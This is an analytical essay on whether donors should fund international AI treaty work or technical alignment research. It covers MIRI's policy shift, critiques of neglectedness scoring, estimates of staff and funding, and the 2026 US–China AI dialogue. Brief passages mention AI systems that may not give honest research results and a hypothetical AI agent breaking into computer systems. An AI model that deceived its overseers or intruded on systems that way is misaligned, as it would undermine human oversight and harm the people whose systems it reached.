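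In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. Early the next year, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its new policy goal was an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Where governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development later.

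MIRI gave two main reasons for turning to policy work. First, it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. In a poll of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence. Second, it had been pleasantly surprised by how the public and policymakers responded to warnings about extinction. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

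Yudkowsky's distinction between local and majoritarian strategies still held, but MIRI changed its estimate of how likely each was to succeed. In 2008 the technical route looked hard, though less hard than the political one. By 2024 MIRI thought the technical route was the harder of the two.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about leaving alignment to people with artificially enhanced intelligence. In 2008 he rejected the idea because enhancing people biologically would take too long and someone would build AI first. He and Soares now think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of ability and should enhance human intelligence first. A halt would remove his old objection by providing the time, but without one the objection seems as good as it was in 2008.

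MIRI's position has since hardened. At the end of 2024, it wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted internationally to suspend frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024). In the draft treaty, which followed in November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. In an opinion piece in The Hill, reported in its June 2026 newsletter (*Announcing*, 2026), MIRI urged the US government to lead a global halt.

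This history is weaker evidence for cooperation than it may look. MIRI concluded that alignment was nearly hopeless on the available schedule, not that treaties usually work, so people who are more optimistic about alignment have no reason to follow it. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work on safety standards, and she expected more from persuading AI companies and scientific advisers than from regulation within one to three years.

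A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would probably gain little political influence and instead put people off technical research. By mid-2026, the record on influence was mixed. Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on AI and international cooperation in April, but said at the event that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat. According to a MIRI memo, China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on AI governance. That would be encouraging, but the memo comes from a group campaigning for an agreement, and willingness to talk doesn't show that China would accept inspectors.

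### The bet on automated research

The most ambitious technical plan now comes from AI companies, which hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues describe this as a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and OpenAI had a team with the same goal before disbanding it. If the plan works, researchers could make decades of progress in a short time, perhaps well before governments could agree on a treaty.

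It would also change which research is most valuable today. Work on whether anyone can trust AI systems' results could add much more than another year of human work on a problem those systems will soon take over, which adds little, because everything afterwards depends on that trust. A related objection on AI Impacts' list is that safety work probably goes best just before someone builds the dangerous system. If so, the next few years may be the most useful for technical research.

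Scher and colleagues grant that automation might work if the companies had a detailed plan and were far more careful than the field is now. But an AI system capable enough to solve the problem quickly may already be dangerous. Researchers would also have to get honest work out of systems they don't yet know how to align.

In a June 2026 post that MIRI quoted, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up. It doesn't present its research as a substitute for cooperation. The companies' bet on technical research is therefore only indirect evidence that the next philanthropic dollar should go there. Companies have their own money for this work, so a donor may add more in areas they neglect.

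A reader made a better argument for donors in the discussion under MIRI's announcement, pointing out that if a pause is likely to be short or fragile, researchers need to be ready before it starts. The reader was writing about research on uploading human minds, but the point also applies to alignment. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their halt only after alignment researchers had years of successful results, so even people who want a treaty need someone to fund the research.

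### Evidence that would change the balance

Events could strengthen or weaken each of these arguments.

| Argument | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will cooperate anyway | A serious but limited incident quickly leads to binding rules, and negotiators make little use of earlier proposals | Incidents produce speeches but no rules, or governments adopt terms that outsiders drafted years before |
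| Cooperation runs out of openings sooner | New groups mostly repeat existing work, or the United States and China ratify a strong treaty | New groups find neglected problems and negotiators use their solutions |
| Monitoring is infeasible or too intrusive | Training keeps getting cheaper, and inspectors miss violations planted to test them | Inspectors reliably find planted violations without searching private homes or data |
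| Global institutions could become tyrannical | Governments use safety monitoring against dissidents, or an inspection body keeps gaining powers | Inspection bodies keep to narrow mandates for many years, including during crises |
| Technical solutions spread by themselves | Rival companies adopt costly safety methods that no law requires | Companies drop methods they know to be useful when a competitor gets ahead |

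Funders could gather some of this evidence now by hiring one team to hide a training run and another to find it, or by recording how many AI companies adopt a published safety method and how long they take. Either study would cost little compared with the programmes it would inform. The argument that governments will cooperate anyway is much harder to test, because the most informative evidence would come from a disaster.

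## The case against judging causes by how neglected they are

Ohl gave cooperation 6 points for neglectedness, and 80,000 Hours has listed the US government's climate spending, about $8 billion a year, as an argument against working on climate change. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would be odd for an entrepreneur to avoid an industry because it had just received a large investment. The comparison isn't decisive, since an entrepreneur might well avoid an industry with too many competitors. Such critics agree that the effect of the next dollar matters more than the average effect, but they doubt that anyone can learn much about it from the total already spent, whether on treaties or on laboratories.

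### Counting the same fact twice

80,000 Hours measures tractability per percentage increase in resources, but many people use the word more loosely to mean how easy it is to make progress, which already depends on how much others have done. A neglected problem may be easier to make progress on because nobody has done the easy work yet, and more important because nobody has fixed it. Someone who scores causes carelessly can therefore give a cause credit for neglect under importance and tractability as well as under neglectedness.

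The research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises company founders on giving, proposed defining tractability as "% of problem solved per marginal resource". Existing spending is then one of several things that determine tractability, along with political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and the amount of coordination required. Multiplying importance by tractability in this sense already gives the good done by the next dollar, so neglectedness doesn't need a separate score.

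Suppose one campaign has $10 million and another has $100 million, and doubling either budget would solve 5% of that campaign's problem. Another $1 million would then solve about 0.5% of the first problem and 0.05% of the second, a tenfold difference. If someone enters those figures as tractability and then also multiplies by neglectedness, the difference becomes a hundredfold. On 80,000 Hours' scales, this double counting is enough to turn a close call into a clear difference.

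People who stick to 80,000 Hours' definitions avoid this mistake, but the Founders Pledge team also objected to the definitions themselves. Anyone who can fill in all three factors can already work out what the next million would achieve, so it isn't clear why they should calculate the factors separately. One reader replied that the separate steps help, because he would struggle to say what another $1,000 does for AI safety research but felt somewhat more able to guess the effect of doubling the field. Another reader thought the two guesses were equally hard, since both need some idea of what it would take to solve the whole problem.

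In its own method, the team first ranks problems by their importance relative to the resources they receive. It then compares them on opposition, incentives and coordination as if they all received the same resources, to see whether the differences are big enough to overturn the ranking. An AI treaty might do well in the first step but badly in the second, because it would face opposition and need coordination however much money its advocates had.

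### The shape of the returns

Past spending on a cause shows how far along its curve of returns it is, but not how steep the curve is there. Oesterheld (2020) argues in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that it is difficult to estimate the value of the next dollar from the resources already invested, because the curves vary between causes in both scale and shape.

*Against neglectedness* suggests estimating the curve from a cause's history and writing the contribution of one more unit of resources as

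(R + 1)^D − R^D

where R is the number of units so far and D measures how slowly returns fall. Compare a cause with 10 units and one with 100. If D is 0.5, the next unit does about three times as much in the smaller cause. If D is 0.9, it does only about 25% more. The same tenfold difference in funding can therefore be a good reason to prefer the smaller cause or hardly a reason at all.

The essay also expects returns to fall more slowly in bigger problems. For example, building a robust system of global governance involves far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so the easy work in governance should take longer to run out. This seems to conflict with Ohl's concession that cooperation would hit diminishing returns before technical research. Both could be right if a huge amount of work remains in global governance but outside advocates can do only a small part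 of it.

Total spending on a cause can also include efforts that cancel each other out. Climate spending, for example, includes campaigns both for and against nuclear power. Spending on AI diplomacy could likewise include one group that wants the United States to share safety research with China and another that wants it to share nothing.

Some problems, such as eliminating an infectious disease, yield little benefit until the work is complete. *Against neglectedness* calls these clustered value problems. If a project takes 1,000 hours and has no value until it is finished, the 900th hour is worth as much as the first, so a large amount of earlier work is not a reason to avoid the project.

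Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a similar objection to charity evaluators who predict the next dollar's return from the last one's. They imagine a farmer who has to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing, so a farmer who judges by past returns would never hire a second. They think campaigns against oppressive customs often work like this. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority stopped.

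Treaties can have the same structure if they only take effect once enough countries join. In another essay on the subject, Feng adds that standards such as AI safety laws become more effective as more places adopt them. A cause may also have fixed startup costs, such as hiring the first staff and working out what to ask for, so *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) recommends looking at what the cause could achieve once those costs are covered.

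But these arguments don't show that money should go to crowded causes. A donor would need to know how close a cause is to the threshold, and Côté and Steuwer accept that in politics people usually can't know this in advance. A well-funded treaty campaign may be one signature short of success, or it may have spent twenty years on a treaty that governments will never sign.

### What other funders may know

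The objections so far treat existing budgets as accidental. But if other funders choose carefully, a large budget may be a sign that a cause is promising.

Suppose two causes, A and B, each start with $110 million. Raising the budget by 1% does 100 units of good in A and 10 units in B, whatever the size of the budget. An extra $1 million is a 0.91% increase in either, so it does about 91 units of good in A and 9 in B. Funders who want the same thing as you, and who know these figures, will move money from B to A. As A grows, a million becomes a smaller percentage of its budget and does less good, while in B it does more. They stop when A has $200 million and B has $20 million:

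- A: $1 million is a 0.5% increase, worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 units.
- B: $1 million is a 5% increase, worth 5 × 10 = 50 units.

B now has a tenth of A's budget, and the next million does as much good in either. Someone who saw only the budgets, and assumed that the causes were otherwise alike, would expect the next million to do ten times as much good in B. If even the first million given to a third cause, C, would do only 30 units of good, the funders would give C nothing, and the most neglected cause would be the worst place for a new donor's money.

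Real funders are less well informed and agree less closely than the argument assumes, but it still partly applies if they are somewhat informed and share some of your values. If causes A and B look equally important and tractable to you, but A gets ten times as much money, the other funders might be biased, or they might know something about A that you don't. Because they might know something, B's expected advantage at the margin is less than tenfold. It would be the full tenfold if funding were random or unrelated to how much good it does by your values.

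It is therefore better to look for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do, such as a difference in values. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that if you care about some outcome K times as much as society does, you should expect about K times the return from working on it, all else being equal. Society funds projects until the next ones look equally good by its own standards. By your standards, the next project aimed at that outcome is then K times as good as the others, and you can calculate this without using the size of anyone's budget.

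### Do governments and foundations share the aim?

The amount governments spend on reducing existential risk seems to be poor evidence of how valuable that work is. Governments have reasons to free ride on each other's efforts and to neglect future generations, and if Shulman and Thornley are right, the US government spends too little even if only Americans' interests count. The current situation is far from one in which well-informed funders who share your values have already taken the best opportunities.

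But governments can have different aims from a donor and still know more than the donor does. If no foreign ministry is designing inspections for AI data centres, ministers may not care enough about the danger, or their diplomats may have learned that the other side would refuse. The first would be a reason to fund the work and the second a reason not to, but the budget is zero either way. A donor can often learn more by asking a few former negotiators which explanation is right.

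Foundations that set out to reduce existential risk are much closer to sharing a new donor's values. If one of them has studied a treaty proposal and turned it down, the donor should take that more seriously than a ministry's indifference. But there are few such foundations, and far fewer people have usually looked at an unfunded proposal than at a cheap stock. Perhaps nobody has read the proposal at all.

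Like the public-goods argument, the difference in values doesn't clearly favour cooperation over technical research, though it might slightly. AI companies have commercial reasons to fund research that makes their products do what customers want, while few businesses gain from a treaty that limits what they can sell. But some technical research has no commercial use either, so the same argument applies to it.

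Treaties also show a limit of the K-times rule. 80,000 Hours considers a regulation whose costs and benefits nearly balance by ordinary standards, so society would accept it but not push for it. Someone who valued the benefits more would see a large gain at almost no cost, and under the rule, the return on lobbying would be nearly infinite. 80,000 Hours says the rule doesn't apply in this case, because other people with similar values are probably already lobbying. It thinks the return is at least K times as good, but can't say whether it is much better than that.

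### In defence of counting

A common reply is that neglectedness is only a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate first. *Against neglectedness* partly agrees, but objects that 80,000 Hours multiplies by neglectedness just as it does by importance. In the comments below the essay, 80,000 Hours answered that its overall view already put AI safety and climate change closer together than the framework alone would.

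Neglectedness is a useful rule of thumb. Someone can make a rough count of a field's staff and budgets in days, while a proper study of what the next grant would achieve might take months. 80,000 Hours accepts that a detailed analysis is always better in principle, but nobody can analyse every opportunity. A student choosing what to specialise in also has to guess at opportunities that don't exist yet.

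The rule also works best where other funders ignore how much good their money does, which may be common. *Against neglectedness* cites a list of 76 British animal charities, of which only four seem to focus on factory farming. The essay offers this as evidence that people don't pick the best work first, but the finding also suggests that good opportunities can go unfunded for a long time. And returns must diminish eventually, since the risk of extinction can't fall below zero.

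The three-factor product is sound if every factor refers to the same problem. Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201*, thinks it works well for comparing reasonably narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and trusts it less for broad or speculative ones. In one of her examples, a plan to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include 100,000 more whom hardly anyone can reach because they live in a war zone. Importance rises about a thousandfold and neglectedness barely changes. Many users assume that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100, so they lower it by at most that much. The plan then looks at least ten times better, even though the next dollar still vaccinates the same people.

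Advocates of an AI treaty could do this by accident if they described their goal as good global governance of all new technology. *ITN 201* recommends defining the problem by the work one intends to count as investment.

### What the critics would estimate instead

Most of the critics would directly estimate the good done by the next grant or hire when a usable estimate is possible. Jason Matheny did this for asteroids. He calculated that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect them would be as cost-effective as saving lives at $2.50 each. He needed to know the system's cost and how much it would reduce the risk, but not how much the world already spent on asteroids.

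A funder could ask what a particular team working on cooperation would do with another $1 million, who would use the results, and what would happen without them. It could ask an alignment group the same questions. The answers would be rough, like Ohl's estimate of 1 in 20. *ITN 201* suggests checking an estimate against one made in a completely different way.

The critics would also find out what is holding a field back. Feng points out that an area with plenty of money may still lack people with the right skills. In its reply to *Against neglectedness*, 80,000 Hours floated a formula for this:

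effective resources = funding^0.5 × talent^0.5

When a field has four times the funding, one more researcher adds twice as much to its effective resources. If each doubling of effective resources brings the same benefit, this advantage cancels out exactly, because the field already has twice the effective resources and each addition is worth half as much. If returns fall more slowly than that, the researcher does more good in the better-funded field. A donor with only money to give might conclude the opposite about the same field.

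The count is still useful, because anyone who wants to estimate a curve from a cause's history, as *Against neglectedness* proposes, needs to know how much people have spent on it and when.

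## How much effort already goes into cooperation

For AI, the groups that work mainly on relations between countries employ roughly 30 people. About 500 people work on AI safety outside technical research, but many of them work on domestic law, company practice or forecasting. Official diplomacy is harder to measure, because presidents, ministers and their staff do much of it alongside other work, and no budget lists their time on AI separately.

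A donor thinking of starting another group to work on US–China agreements needs to know how many such groups exist. The number of official talks is a better measure of whether governments take the subject seriously. Switching between these counts can make the same field look empty or crowded, and none of them is enough on its own to estimate the value of the next dollar.

### Ohl's $57 million

Ohl listed eight organisations that did research or advocacy on cooperation against AI risk or engineered pandemics. Their budgets came to about $57 million a year. He doubled this to $114 million to allow for work on subjects like trade and climate, which might also help cooperation on these risks.

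The $57 million is too high as a measure of cooperation work because it includes the organisations' other activities, as Ohl acknowledged. He also used the top of each range where he was unsure. He had no budget for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so he assigned it a share of its parent school's $598 million budget in proportion to its faculty. That gave a range of $3 million to $15 million, with a midpoint of $9 million, and he added $15 million to the total. Using the bottom of each range would reduce the total to about $37 million.

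The estimate is far too low as a measure of all the effort that bears on cooperation. It leaves out foreign ministries, the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO) and university departments. Ohl mentioned most of these, but he accounted for them only through the doubling, which isn't based on any data.

The total also includes little money for work on AI. Up to $34 million belonged to two groups that work on biological threats. The four groups concerned mainly with AI together had about $13 million, of which $8 million belonged to the Partnership on AI, which was founded by technology companies and works on many subjects besides catastrophe. One of the other three, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

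### People working on AI safety

The best recent headcount for AI safety is Stephen McAleese's, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. He estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, such as governance, policy research and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, which implies that technical work doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold.

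McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on AI safety. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from a more thorough search. But he also found that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar had risen from 45 to over 300, so most of the growth is probably real.

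McAleese's figures have errors in both directions. His technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. A reader who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he counted there worked on the governance of very advanced AI. Other readers thought the total was too low, because many academics study AI safety outside organisations that use the name. One suggested searching Chinese research institutes. His counts of 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI also look low for companies of their size.

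He didn't record how many of the 500 work on international matters, but his list allows a rough estimate. Four of the organisations exist mainly to bring countries together on AI:

- the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with the UN in Geneva (10 people)
- Concordia AI, a Beijing group that promotes cooperation between China and other countries (8)
- the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists (8)
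- the International AI Governance Alliance (1).

That makes 27 people, or about 6% of the non-technical total. Adding MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign for an international halt or ban, brings the count to 62. Adding The Future Society and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which do a good deal of international work, brings it to 90, or 18%. Larger groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI also have some staff who study international agreements, while some of the 90 work on domestic policy. A range of 30 to 100 people working on cooperation seems reasonable, which would mean between 6 and 20 technical researchers for each of them.

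McAleese classed nine organisations with 79 staff as advocacy groups, which gives about eight technical researchers for each advocate. Many of those advocates lobby their own governments about domestic law, so there must be even more technical researchers for each advocate of international agreements.

The size of the Safe AI Forum gives some idea of what unofficial diplomacy costs. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, its staff of eight costs $1.6 million a year before travel and venues. A funder could double a programme like this for less than the amount of many technical grants, but finding twice as many scientists whom both governments listen to may be harder.

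Governments employ some of the people in these counts. McAleese put the UK's AI Security Institute at 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff, the European AI Office at 50, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its Chinese counterpart at 10 each. These four bodies account for 95 of the 489 people on the non-technical list. Their staff mostly test models or apply domestic rules, but a treaty would need people with the same skills. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that technical staff for a link between the American and Chinese governments could work in the existing safety institutes.

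### Money for AI safety

Funding has grown faster than headcount. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers last updated on 1 November, gives figures for 13 funders. These figures total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

Both totals are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. Another $250 million should come from the OpenAI Foundation, which was finalising at least $130 million in grants in June but had not published a list of them by November. The totals also leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own staff.

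Most of the traceable funding goes to technical work. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. It has also promised one technical group, Redwood Research, more than $70 million over two years. That is about $35 million a year, close to Ohl's low estimate for the whole cooperation field in 2021.

The largest identifiable funder of cooperation is the Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation. It funds AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, as well as governance work in Europe. Its grantees include the Simon Institute. Manifund cites an August job posting in which Astralis said it had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Over its first 18 months it had raised and deployed a little more than $30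 million.

If Astralis reaches its target, it will provide about 5% of the money in the digest, and only part of that will go to cooperation. Other funders also pay for some cooperation work, so the 5% is only a rough guide to the field's share, though it is close to the 6% of non-technical staff in the four organisations above. Astralis alone may soon be distributing more money than the $57 million Ohl found in the entire field, so his figure is probably well out of date.

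An estimate of funding for international cooperation can easily include money for other kinds of cooperation. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million this year, lists cooperation among its interests, but it means cooperation between advanced AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections that rival AI companies carry out on each other. This is cooperation between companies rather than countries, though a treaty could use the same methods.

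The funding looks too large for the headcount. Dividing $570 million by McAleese's 1,100 people gives more than $500,000 each, even though companies and governments pay many of them. This is partly because funders also buy computing power, run training programmes and announce several years of support at once. But the gap also suggests that McAleese missed many people, as his readers said.

### Pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids

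The figures for other risks are less precise than those for AI, and most are a few years old, so they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons and has nearly universal membership, but it has no inspectors. In *The Precipice*, Ord pointed out that the office supporting it had four employees and a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that develops drugs and vaccines against biological threats, had a budget of about $1 billion in 2024. The WHO also works on pandemics, but most of its budget of about $2.1 billion a year for 2026 and 2027 pays for other health programmes.

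For nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year, some 300 times that of the biological weapons office. It spends more than a third of this on checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The US government's nonproliferation programme, which secures dangerous materials and develops ways to detect them, gets about $2.5 billion a year. The MacArthur Foundation, long the biggest private funder of nuclear policy work, decided in 2021 to leave the field, and by common estimates, total philanthropic spending fell from nearly $50 million a year to about $30 million. Remaining funders include Longview Philanthropy, which runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund.

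Nearly all work on asteroid defence is technical. NASA has recently spent about $200 million a year on it, though the amount varies a lot as missions start and finish. Two international networks, set up on the UN's recommendation, share warnings and plan possible missions. Neither has much of a budget, because their member space agencies cover their own costs.

| Risk | Groups devoted to cooperation | All non-technical work | Official bodies | Technical work |
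|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30–100 people (2025); Astralis plans about $100 million, partly for other work (2026) | About 500 people (2025) | 95 of those 500 people, plus diplomats' and ministers' time | About 600 people (2025); $351 million from Coefficient Giving, including security and field-building (2025) |
| Engineered pandemics and biological weapons | No separate count | Up to $34 million at the two groups Ohl counted (about 2020) | $1.4 million for the weapons convention's office (2020); $2.1 billion a year for the WHO (2026–27) | About $1 billion at BARDA (2024) |
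| Nuclear war | No separate count | About $30 million a year in philanthropy | About €400 million a year at the IAEA | About $2.5 billion a year in the US nonproliferation programme |
| Asteroids | No separate count | No reliable estimate | Two networks whose members pay their own costs | About $200 million a year at NASA |

The official figures mostly measure the cost of running existing agreements, so they are a poor guide to how many people are trying to negotiate new ones. The salary of an inspector at an enrichment plant, for example, pays for carrying out an agreement that governments made decades ago. The technical column also includes some diplomacy, because some of the American nonproliferation money pays for joint work with other countries.

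A neglectedness score can depend heavily on what is counted. On the 80,000 Hours scale, counting all 489 people instead of 27 lowers AI cooperation's score by about two and a half points. For biological threats, counting the whole WHO instead of only the weapons convention's office lowers the score by more than six points, well over the four that make a clear difference. Ohl's neglectedness score of 6 therefore means little unless we know what he was counting.

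### Ohl's signs that the field is no longer neglected

Ohl thought government attention was a better measure than money. He named three kinds of event that would show cooperation on existential risk was no longer neglected: a binding treaty ratified by the United States and China with support from a major international body, an EU-wide regulation to monitor at least one existential risk, and a major-party US presidential nominee making cooperation on such a risk a campaign issue.

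Taken literally, these signs are easy to meet. The United States and China had both joined the Biological Weapons Convention by 1984, and both belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ohl's own example of a campaign issue, climate change in Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, came from the year before he wrote. The signs are informative only if they refer to new commitments on AI or engineered pandemics, preferably with some monitoring.

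On that reading, the EU has met one of them for AI. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of human control and help with making biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules by demanding information, evaluating models itself, and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The rules cover models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, including in the US and China, but they exclude military systems and would do little about a secret project in another country.

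The election sign can't appear before the 2028 campaign. Some members of Congress already want much more than cooperation. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current name for AI in general.) But this is one representative's proposal, not a nominee's platform, and a national ban wouldn't necessarily involve other countries.

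There is also no binding AI treaty. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump rejected global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Cooperation on pandemics is only a little stronger. The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States had already begun leaving the organisation.

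In 2021, the main US–China contact on AI safety that Ohl could point to was a set of unofficial talks between a former Chinese ambassador and the president of an American think tank. He wrote in the same post that the subject would look less neglected if official talks began. This weaker sign has clearly appeared. American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in 2026 the two governments set up a regular dialogue.

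### The US–China dialogue

The US-China dialogue on AI grew out of trade negotiations. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed AI during economic consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. Four days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

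Their statements were short and nearly identical. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government one "in November 2026", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither passage commits either country to any limits. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the AI agreement as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered a $30 billion tariff arrangement and a trade council. Including AI in a broader agreement may help the dialogue, because officials who already meet about tariffs can easily add AI to the agenda, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the dialogue.

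Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would go further than exchanging views because it could let each government check the other's claims about a model, although a rival could also learn what to look for from good tests of dangerous abilities.

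After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create joint safety mechanisms (the Polish broadcaster TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*), and said at the same press conference that he would bar American companies from building data centres abroad.

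The military understanding is weaker than it sounds. According to VOA, it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, and they have yet to settle which operations it covers and how much human involvement is enough. Without that standard, a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds could count as involved in the decision.

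The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. There seem to have been no reports by early December that the round took place. The governments may have met quietly or postponed the meeting, so it is too early to say that they missed their deadline.

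Other contacts have continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. Disagreement within the US administration has slowed work on a written understanding about preventing military accidents. A joint statement by the leaders of the United States, China and Russia mentioned reducing nuclear risks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

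By the measure Ohl preferred, AI cooperation is much less neglected than it was in 2021. Two presidents have discussed it in person, and senior ministers run the talks, which have produced few details so far. Triolo told VOA that before an incident channel could work, each country would need a system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to run the channel. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country.

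Other experts VOA consulted had different views on which incidents the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. A channel that covers only incidents that have already caused damage would miss the near-accidents engineers could learn most from, but governments will be reluctant to report failures that reveal what their best systems can do.

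Someone has to draft the definitions, thresholds and rules for protecting secrets, and probably only dozens of specialists outside government could help. A donor could reasonably see this as a gap. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the current US-China relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. If he is right, more drafting will achieve little until the relationship improves, however few people are doing it.

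## How fast the returns to more effort fall

There are between 6 and 20 technical AI safety researchers for every person working on international AI cooperation. The faster returns fall as a field grows, the more this gap favours adding effort to cooperation. Nobody has measured how fast they fall in either field, so people who compare the two usually assume that each doubling of resources adds the same benefit.

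### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt derives this assumption from ignorance about how hard a problem is. He models a problem that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Work on it achieves nothing until total spending reaches some amount D, and then solves it completely. Nobody knows D in advance, even to the nearest factor of ten.

He suggests spreading belief about D evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that a total of R solves the problem is

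P(R) = ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose x is $1 million and y is $10 billion. That range covers four tenfold steps, so each step adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. If a solution is worth B, the expected benefit is B × P(R). Differentiating gives the value of the next dollar:

marginal value = B / (R × ln(y/x)) = k/R

Here k stands for everything that doesn't depend on past spending. Once spending has reached $100 million, another $1 million raises the chance of success by about 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.011 points once it has reached $1 billion.

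These are the odds before any work starts. Once $100 million has been spent without success, we know that D is higher than that, which narrows the range. The next million then has a 0.22% chance of solving the problem. After $1 billion has failed, the chance is 0.043%, so the value of another million falls fivefold instead of tenfold. But this assumes that $10 billion would certainly be enough. If we start with even odds that no amount of money would work, which seems the better assumption for an AI treaty, the value falls about eightfold, because failure is also evidence that the problem is hopeless.

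The model applies only to people who are this uncertain about a problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that they assign no more than 30% probability to any single tenfold range of difficulty.

### Which total counts

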